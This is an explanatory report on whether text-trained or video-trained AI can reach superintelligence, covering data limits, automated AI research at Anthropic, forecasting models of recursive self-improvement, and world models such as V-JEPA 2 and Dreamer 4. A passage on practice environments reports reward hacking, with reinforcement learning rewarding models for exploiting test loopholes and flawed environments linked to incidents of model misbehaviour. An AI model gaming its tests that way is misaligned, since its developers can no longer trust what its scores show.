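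The 4.4-point advantage should be read with caution. The advantage did not grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters and about 1.2 points at 590 and 874 million, and there was no advantage at one of the six sizes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how much the results would change if they repeated the training, so some of the variation could be chance. During the largest network's training, pictures consistently helped with finding locations, following routes and planning. On the other three kinds of task, including geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was within 0.6 points of zero.

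The design also limits what the experiment can show about video. The networks saw only still images, so they couldn't learn how things move. Training penalized errors only on text, which encouraged the networks to learn from a picture only what helped them predict nearby words. A network that had to predict how a scene would change could learn more from the same data, or it could use its capacity on irrelevant detail. Also, 3 billion active parameters is small for 2026. At larger sizes the benefit might keep growing, or text-only training might catch up.

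Training on pictures also takes computing that a developer could use for more text. In July, in their earlier study of training on text and images together, Wu and colleagues estimated how much more total computing a developer needs to predict text as well as a text-only network does. The increase was 4.7 percent when image data came to a tenth of the amount of text, 9.8 percent at two-tenths, and 16.9 percent at three-tenths. That is a moderate increase for a model that can see. It is less clear whether the spatial reasoning alone justifies it, because the same computing could go into training on written puzzles about routes and blocks, and neither study compared pictures with that alternative.

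### What carries over from text to vision

Most multimodal models still start as language models, to which developers add a vision encoder. If general ability comes mainly from text, a better language model should produce a better multimodal model, even when the visual training stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* by training more than 150 vision-language models from 34 language models in seven families. Each used the same vision encoder and was trained in two stages, first on about 5 million examples for the connector alone and then on about 12 million for the whole model.

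The researchers gave each language model a score, *S*, for its ability with text, based on more than 200 tests. They then found that a simple formula predicted the finished model's average accuracy, *P*, on 35 tests that involve images:

*P = A·S + (B₀ − B₁·S)·ln D + P₀*.

Here *D* is the amount of training data with images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The first term means that a model that is better with text starts out better with images. The second means that more image data helps, but with diminishing returns, and helps strong language models less than weak ones. On average the formula was off by about 1.3 percentage points. The researchers also fitted the link between text ability and early image scores on models of up to 8 billion parameters, then used it to predict the scores of two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The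 predictions were off by 1.9 and 0.7 points.

So a developer can forecast much of a model's performance with images before the model has seen any, as we would expect if text pretraining supplies most of the general ability. But the tests favor this result. They include science problems with diagrams, charts and scanned documents, where reading the image is often easy and the rest is reasoning that the model could have learned from text. Performance on a test of whether a stack of dishes is about to fall might depend much less on *S*. The vision encoder had also already learned to see from captioned images, so the study shows that knowledge from text is useful to a system that can see, but doesn't test whether text could teach a system to see.

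Higher scores on some of the text tests went with lower scores on images, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to those tests. Language models fresh from pretraining also gained more from additional image data than versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues had earlier found that the reasoning that carries over to images comes mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing, while the ability to perceive what is in a picture depends more on a wide variety of text and on the later visual training.

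Across these experiments, more knowledge passes from text to vision than from vision to text. Levine's explanation would predict this, since text already contains people's conclusions about what they saw. The exception is spatial planning, where the same network seems to learn something from pictures that it does not learn as quickly from words.

### When the text runs out

Even if models learn more per byte from text, the supply of text is limited. Tong and colleagues describe high-quality text as close to exhaustion and give this as a practical reason to turn to video. People have announced this limit before. In the version of his argument that Le records, LeCun treated 10 trillion tokens as nearly all the good public text on the internet, but his slide from September 2025 shows language models training on three times as much.

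The best-known estimate of how much public human text is usable for training comes from *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. After adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text, they estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun, and most likely around 2028.

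A rough calculation shows why 2028 is plausible. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock. Tong and colleagues' exponents for language imply that the optimal amount of data grows eightfold when computing grows 35- to 55-fold. Epoch AI had estimated that the computing used to train leading models was growing at least fourfold a year, and at that pace the increase takes a little under three years. The date would be earlier if developers train on more text than this optimum, as many do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. It would be later if computing grows more slowly or if developers find ways for models to learn more from each token.

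Text also would not run out suddenly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training it on fresh text, after which repetition helped less and less. Companies and individuals also hold large amounts of text that is not public. LeCun is promoting a project called Tapestry that could make use of some of it. According to The Next Web, each participating country, university or company would train a copy of a shared model on its own data and send only the resulting parameters to a central server.

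There is no comparable shortage of video. According to LeCun's slide, people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes, as many hours as a young child has been awake in its life. That is about 280 million hours a year. Developers can also turn the speech in video into text, but even if every hour contained nonstop talk at 150 words a minute, a year of uploads would add only about 2.5 trillion words to a stock of 300 trillion tokens. To get much more out of video, a model has to learn from the pictures, and in experiments so far this has brought only modest benefits outside seeing, moving and spatial planning.

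Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to learn from, is already part of ordinary training. One common method is to have a model rewrite good documents in different styles. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared two ways of using the same source text for its Kimi K2 model. A model trained on the original text ten times scored 23.8 percent on a test of factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored 28.9 percent. The rewrites contained no new facts, but they helped the model remember the existing ones.

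Errors can build up when models learn from synthetic text, which other models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that if each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear and the text eventually degenerates. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this does not happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do. Even then, a model that rewrites a description of Lima cannot add a street that the description left out. Synthetic text can go beyond its sources in fields where something outside the model can check it. For example, developers can run a program or test a proof with a proof checker, then keep the correct results as new training data.

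Reinforcement learning relieves the shortage in a similar way. The model produces its own attempts, so developers need tasks and a reliable way to mark the attempts. But it provides much less information per token than reading does. An attempt at a hard problem may run to 10,000 tokens, and a mark of right or wrong contains at most one bit, while 10,000 tokens of human text contain about 29,000 bits by the estimate above. That bit may still be more useful, because it concerns the model's own mistakes on a problem that matters, whereas much of the information in ordinary text is about which of two synonyms a writer chose.

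A shortage of human text will therefore affect some fields sooner than others. In mathematics and programming, developers can generate problems almost without limit and check the answers easily. They can't do the same for the history of a small town, or for advice on a custody dispute, where the results of the advice take years to appear. On such subjects, models still depend mostly on what people have written.

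## How text-trained systems could reach superintelligence

Mathematics and programming, where developers can generate practice problems almost without limit, also make up much of the work of AI research. The strongest argument for the text route builds on this:

1. Programs, proofs and most other parts of AI research take the form of text.
2. A system trained mainly on text can become as good at this work as the best people.
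3. Many copies of that system can then do AI research faster than people can.
4. Their research leads to better systems, which are better at research in turn.
5. These systems eventually supply whatever the first ones lacked, such as perception or control of a body, and surpass people at nearly all cognitive work.

If this is right, text could lead to superintelligence even if the final system is not a language model. Much of the evidence about what text leaves out doesn't count against this argument, because a system that doesn't know how hard to squeeze a ripe peach might still write the training program for one that does.

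The first step is mostly true. An AI researcher picks a question, writes code for an experiment, starts it with a typed command, reads the results and decides what to try next. Unlike a chemist, the researcher doesn't need hands to carry out the experiment, because it runs on a computer. The main exceptions are making chips and building data centers. The other four steps are harder to establish.

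### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked out the argument in the most detail. Its scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of the research that produces their successors. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

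The group also built a mathematical model, which it describes in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model's first stage, AI automates coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers. The milestones have these definitions:

| Milestone | What the system can do |
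|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automate all AI research, with taste equal to the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the project's top researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
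| Superintelligence | Beat the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version of the first stage. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The time until the speedup reaches the level of an automated coder, *u\**, is then

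*t = d · log₂[(u\* − 1)/(u − 1)]*.

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speedup of 20, which give *t* = 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. If AI actually made programmers only 4 percent faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the wait would be about 44 months. Even a very large error in the present speedup therefore adds less than two years. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the doubling continues at the same pace.

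The third stage depends on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas become harder to find. Suppose one doubling of ability takes 6 months and each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, unless the systems approached some other limit first. If each doubling takes longer than the last, progress slows instead. In some of the group's simulations, superintelligence comes months after the superhuman AI researcher, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

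The latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), responds to a November estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, and they kept only the runs of their model that matched this figure. As a result, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

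The revision also counts against the model, because three months earlier even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an acceleration by November. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had already criticized the original for having 33 parameters, one of which could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project calls the model's conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough," so the model is least informative about the fifth step, where a system excellent at AI research has to become excellent at everything else.

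### Proofs and algorithms in 2026

The best support for the second step comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the speed of a fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force, and that a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

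A month later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is very hard. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The new construction matters because a system limited to known techniques would soon run out of improvements to make in AI research.

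Models have also designed algorithms, which is closer to what AI researchers do. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

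These results are superhuman, since experts had tried and failed to get them. But they come from fields where one can check an answer. A proof checker can verify every line of a proof, but there is no comparable test for which research project deserves a year of a company's computing. People had also chosen most of the problems long before, and these were famous partly because a solution would be easy to recognize.

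Not all the models behind these results were trained on text alone. Khanna and colleagues used a later version of GPT-6 Astra, which also learned from images, audio and video. The proofs are text, and video probably didn't help much with the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody has repeated the work with a text-only model. The results are therefore evidence for the text route, but only indirect evidence for text-only learning.

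### How much AI research models already do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the third step from inside a leading company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code, not their value.

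Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small AI training program run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so this doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison with the person is still informative because both had the same task.

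Claude has also run a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

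Models were still weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview improved on that the following April, winning 64 percent. The test favored the models because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent.

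In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the combined effect of all this on progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on the company's unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

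Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for thinking AI caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

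There is now good evidence for the third step and some for the fourth. Language models are speeding up the research that improves language models, although people still largely direct that research.

### Whether errors compound

LeCun has long argued that a system that writes one token after another cannot do long pieces of work reliably. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the answer can't recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

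*P = (1 − e)ⁿ*.

With *e* = 0.001, this is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. If it were true of language models, they could never finish a long proof or a large program, and making them somewhat more accurate would help little.

The formula treats errors as independent, but a model's errors tend to cluster on problems that are too hard for it. For example, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each might contain 1,000 errors in total. About 370 answers would contain no errors if the errors fell at random, but 900 would contain none if they all fell in the same 100 answers, even though the error rate per token is the same.

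The bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes nobody ever corrects an error. Programmers make mistakes all day, but when the program crashes or a test fails, they go back and fix them. Suppose a model notices and repairs 99 percent of its errors. The rate of uncorrected errors per token falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of success after 10,000 tokens rises from under 0.01 percent to about 90 percent. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after another, almost all of them wrong guesses, until it found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

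METR's measurements of long tasks show that the formula describes recent models poorly. METR rates a programming task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours two years later. The second figure is imprecise because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In LeCun's formula, a success rate of one half means that *e* is about 0.69/*n*. If *n* grows in proportion to the length of the task, the rate of fatal errors fell about 180-fold in two years.

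LeCun's argument still has some merit for tasks where mistakes go unnoticed. If a model misreads a clause on page 3 of a contract, no failing test reveals the mistake, as one might in programming, and the next 50 pages of advice may build on it. A person would have the same difficulty, so the problem comes more from working without feedback than from predicting tokens. But it suggests that success on long programming tasks is a poor guide to how models will do on equally long tasks of other kinds.

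### Whether imitation has a ceiling

A model that predicted human writing perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included. It seems to follow that a model trained on text can approach human ability but never exceed it.

Even pretraining rewards some abilities that the writers of the text did not have, because a text can be much harder to predict than it was to write. Someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying. A chemist writes down the color that a solution turned, but a model has to work out the color from the description of the experiment. Pretraining may still fail to produce these abilities.

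Reinforcement learning trains a model without human examples. Suppose a model can solve a difficult problem once in 100 attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47 percent. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely, and the model can move on to problems it could not have solved before. No person needs to have known the solution, as long as something can recognize it, so a model could get beyond the mathematics in its training text.

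In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that help to separate the two stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI to use pretraining loss, the average penalty for failing to predict text, as a common measure of how advanced models are. Kaplan objected that the loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the scores that Kaplan cited for four OpenAI models, on Anthropic's general index of ability:

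| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, yet o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that imitating text does not determine a model's final level of ability. However, none of these models was superhuman in general, and the tests behind capability indexes mostly have clear answers, which favors models trained on such problems.

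Badly designed practice problems can also do harm. Anthropic's models practice in thousands of environments, and according to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of bad behavior by models. If a test has a loophole, reinforcement learning rewards the model for finding it. Where no reliable test exists, as with much legal or political judgment, it is still unclear how far a model can surpass the people whose writing and ratings it learned from. One hope is that skills learned in fields with reliable tests will carry over to fields without them. Another is that a sufficiently good AI researcher would find a training method that needs fewer checks.

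### Compute and slow experiments

A system skilled with text still needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments. In AI research, a good idea is of little use until someone tests it, and testing takes computers that the company could use for other work. If the supply of compute limits research, a million excellent AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how strong this limit is. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. Capability depends on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each has contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, the overall rate of progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they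 have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra then assumes that research output depends equally on labor, *L*, and compute for experiments, *K*:

*R = √(L × K)*.

If *K* grows only as before, tripling *R* takes nine times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is that AI must make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the company's progress. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

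Under this formula, more labor always helps, though less and less. A hundred times the labor gives ten times the research. A stricter limit applies if some part of the work can't go faster at all. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, a process that is 90 percent automated can speed up at most tenfold, even if the automated part takes no time, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

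Kaplan's December account is the best recent evidence that companies can make a lot of progress without enormous training runs. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in what models can do, and that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

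But the count covers only the training of each finished model, not the experiments that led to it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms have mattered more than bigger training runs, that may be because companies could afford to test so many algorithms.

Some improvements also depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with the transformer in 2017 and 2018 brought a huge gain, which grows as the networks get larger. A researcher limited to small experiments might have underrated the transformer or missed it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic progress would have been slower if data centers had not been built. The answer matters for the fourth step, because a rapid takeoff by software alone requires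 algorithms to keep improving while total compute stays the same. Historical data can't easily settle this, since algorithms improved while compute was growing.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, and the finding covers only one year. Limited compute seems more likely to slow the feedback between AI and AI research than to stop it. AI researchers could look for ways to learn more from each experiment, and Lifland expects them to move toward research that needs more thought and less compute.

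Outside AI research, progress often has to wait for physical processes. A new chip factory takes years to build, and robots learn partly from recordings that someone has to make. Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself, but cites no experiment. A capable system could do part of the work in simulation, as Google's Argon did with the pedal bin. The fifth step also needs only the perception and control that cognitive work requires, not the ability to do every physical job. In medicine, a superintelligent system might design a better drug in an afternoon but still have to wait 20 years to learn the effects of taking it for that long.

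## Models that learn from video

The main alternative to learning from text is learning from video. A camera records cups falling and people cooking without anyone having to describe them, so a model trained to predict such scenes might learn how the physical world behaves. People call most of these systems world models, a term Tech Brew (2025) describes as "definitionally vague." The systems differ mainly in what they predict. Some predict the picture itself, some a compressed description of it, and some build a three-dimensional scene.

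### Predicting the picture

Generative video models such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, which has since closed, predict the picture. Most use diffusion. During training, software mixes a video clip with random noise,

*mixture = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × clip*,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network receives the mixture, usually with a caption, and learns which way to change it to get back to the clip. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and a written request and removes the noise in steps.

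An interactive model also takes actions as input. It produces the next frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest key press or camera movement, so the user can move around in the generated scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, works this way. In *China’s Response To Google’s Genie*, Osawa describes a public version called Project Genie and a Chinese competitor, PixVerse's R1.

LeCun's definition of a world model requires an action as input, so only interactive models meet it. A user who wants Veo to show what happens when someone pushes a glass has to describe the push in the prompt, and that description may already include the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have learned how apples fall, or it may only be following text that describes the fall.

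Video generators can also lose track of whatever leaves the frame. World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, deals with this by giving every picture a position in three-dimensional space. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that takes one or more photographs and a camera path and generates the views along that path. According to the company, two or three photographs are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and the model fills in whatever they don't show. This is useful for games, films and robot simulators. But a model that can show a kitchen from the other side of the room can't necessarily predict what will happen if someone leaves the stove on.

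### Predicting a description of the picture

LeCun thinks predicting pixels is a mistake. In an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he said a generative model that tries to predict "every detail of the future" will fail, because the world is unpredictable.

Suppose a ball reaches a fork and is equally likely to go left (position 0) or right (position 1). If training penalizes the squared error, a prediction *g* has an expected penalty of ½*g*² + ½(1 − *g*)², which is lowest at *g* = ½. The best prediction therefore puts the ball in the middle, where it never goes. Diffusion models avoid this averaging by generating one of the possible outcomes, so blurry predictions are no longer a strong objection to generative video. A stronger objection is that the model still uses much of its capacity for details that don't matter, such as the exact position of every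 blade of grass.

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 to avoid this. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known version for video, which Meta built while LeCun worked there. Training repeats these steps:

1. Software cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
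3. A second network, the predictor, takes these vectors and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the vectors for the hidden patches.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

No step requires the system to reproduce a picture, so the encoder can leave out anything that the predictor cannot predict. However, if the encoder gave every clip the same vector, the predictions would be perfect but the vectors would contain no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse, and the slowly updated copy in step 4 helps to prevent it. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains several such tricks with one theory, in which each feature either grows or dies out early in training depending on the ratio of two opposing effects.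 Experiments in more than 800 training setups confirmed the theory's main prediction, though they used tables of data instead of video.

A JEPA keeps what is predictable, which is not always what is useful. It would discard the unpredictable result of a dice roll, even though a gambler needs to know it, and keep the predictable motion of a ceiling fan, which a robot clearing the table can ignore.

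### Planning with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 first learned from 22 million videos totaling more than a million hours. Its encoder has about a billion parameters. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The new predictor takes the current scene and a movement and predicts the vectors for the next scene.

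To plan, a user supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place, and the encoder turns it into vectors, *z*(goal). The planning software draws 800 random movements, runs each one through the predictor, and scores it by

*score = | predicted vectors after the movement − z(goal) |*,

where lower is better. It then draws new movements similar to the best ones and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the final choice, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. Each movement takes about 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds.

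Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
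| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

They also tested Cosmos, NVIDIA's generative video model, after training it on similar robot data. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, but it needed four minutes to plan each movement and never moved a cup or a box to a new place. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80 percent of the time with the cup and 50 percent with the box. The comparison supports LeCun's preference for predicting descriptions. However, the planner tried only 80 candidate movements at a time with Cosmos, and the team that ran the comparison had built V-JEPA 2.

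People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, so the planner could plan just one movement ahead. They also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked.

Longer plans are difficult for two reasons. With ten possible movements at each step, there are 10 billion sequences of ten steps. Errors also build up when the predictor's output becomes its next input. LeCun makes the same objection about errors to language models. In both cases, the remedy is to check what actually happened and correct the plan.

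V-JEPA 2 also weakens the argument that children become intelligent because they see so much. Its million hours of video is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the robot failed to grasp a box in three out of four attempts. The videos had low resolution, and a child also moves and touches things, but if hours of video mattered most, V-JEPA 2 should have done better.

### Finding diamonds in Minecraft from recordings

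A generative model has produced the best example of learning a long task from video. To get diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier program, Dreamer, that learned to find diamonds within 100 million steps of play. A robot could not practice like that without breaking things, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained its successor, Dreamer 4, only on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

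Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognize when it had completed a task. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, without access to the game.

Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. They also trained an agent built on Gemma 3, a language model that can process images, to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of worlds and found no diamonds. This agent had no practice inside a world model, so the comparison favors Dreamer 4. But when Hafner and colleagues trained both systems only to imitate, starting from the video model still worked better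 than starting from Gemma 3.

The most important result for the video route is that few of the recordings needed to include actions. With mouse and keyboard data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the network predicted the effects of actions with 85 percent of the full model's accuracy on one measure and 100 percent on another. In another test, it received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but it still predicted their effects fairly well in two other regions, full of lava or black towers, which it had seen only in video without actions. V-JEPA 2's results with 62 hours of robot data also suggest that a model can learn most of what it needs from video alone and then learn the effects of actions from a much smaller set of recordings.

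However, the researchers gave Dreamer 4 an ordered list of subtasks leading to a diamond, so it did not work out the steps itself. Its world model also takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Dreamer 4 also shows that generative models can be fast. It predicts frames in compressed form and generates 21 a second on one graphics processor. It differs less from a JEPA such as V-JEPA 2 than LeCun's criticism suggests, because both predict compressed descriptions, though only Dreamer 4's must contain enough detail to redraw the frame.

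### Visual tasks that Veo 3 was not trained for

Language models became general once they could do new tasks from written instructions alone. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether video models are becoming general in the same way. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and it produced an eight-second video that started from the picture. They analyzed 18,384 videos. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove a background, show which things float, and move a dot through a maze, all without specific training for these tasks.

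For most of the 62 tasks in the broad survey, Wiedemer and colleagues used a low bar, taking even one success in 12 videos as a sign that Veo 3 had the ability. They measured seven tasks more carefully. On 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 produced a correct path within ten attempts 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. When asked to line up the animals in a picture, Veo 3 showed the right number of animals within ten attempts up to 93 percent of the time. The researchers say a perfect model should easily get this right every time.

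They also gave the mazes to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from the same year. When they wrote the mazes as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes and worse on 9-by-9 ones. It struggled with mazes given as pictures. Working through a spatial problem in pictures can therefore help, but solving mazes doesn't require video. A language model with access to a computer can write a short program that solves a maze of any size, once it has the maze as text.

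Veo 3 also depends on language. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each request before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes and some other important tasks from the picture alone, so the language model doesn't explain all of Veo 3's results. The wording of the request also mattered. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best wording beat the worst by 40 percentage points on simple shapes and 64 on random patterns.

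By late 2026, Google's video models were harder to treat as separate from language models, because Gemini Omni Flash had learned from both text and video. If such a model became generally intelligent, it would be hard to tell whether video was the reason.

### Physical laws or similar cases

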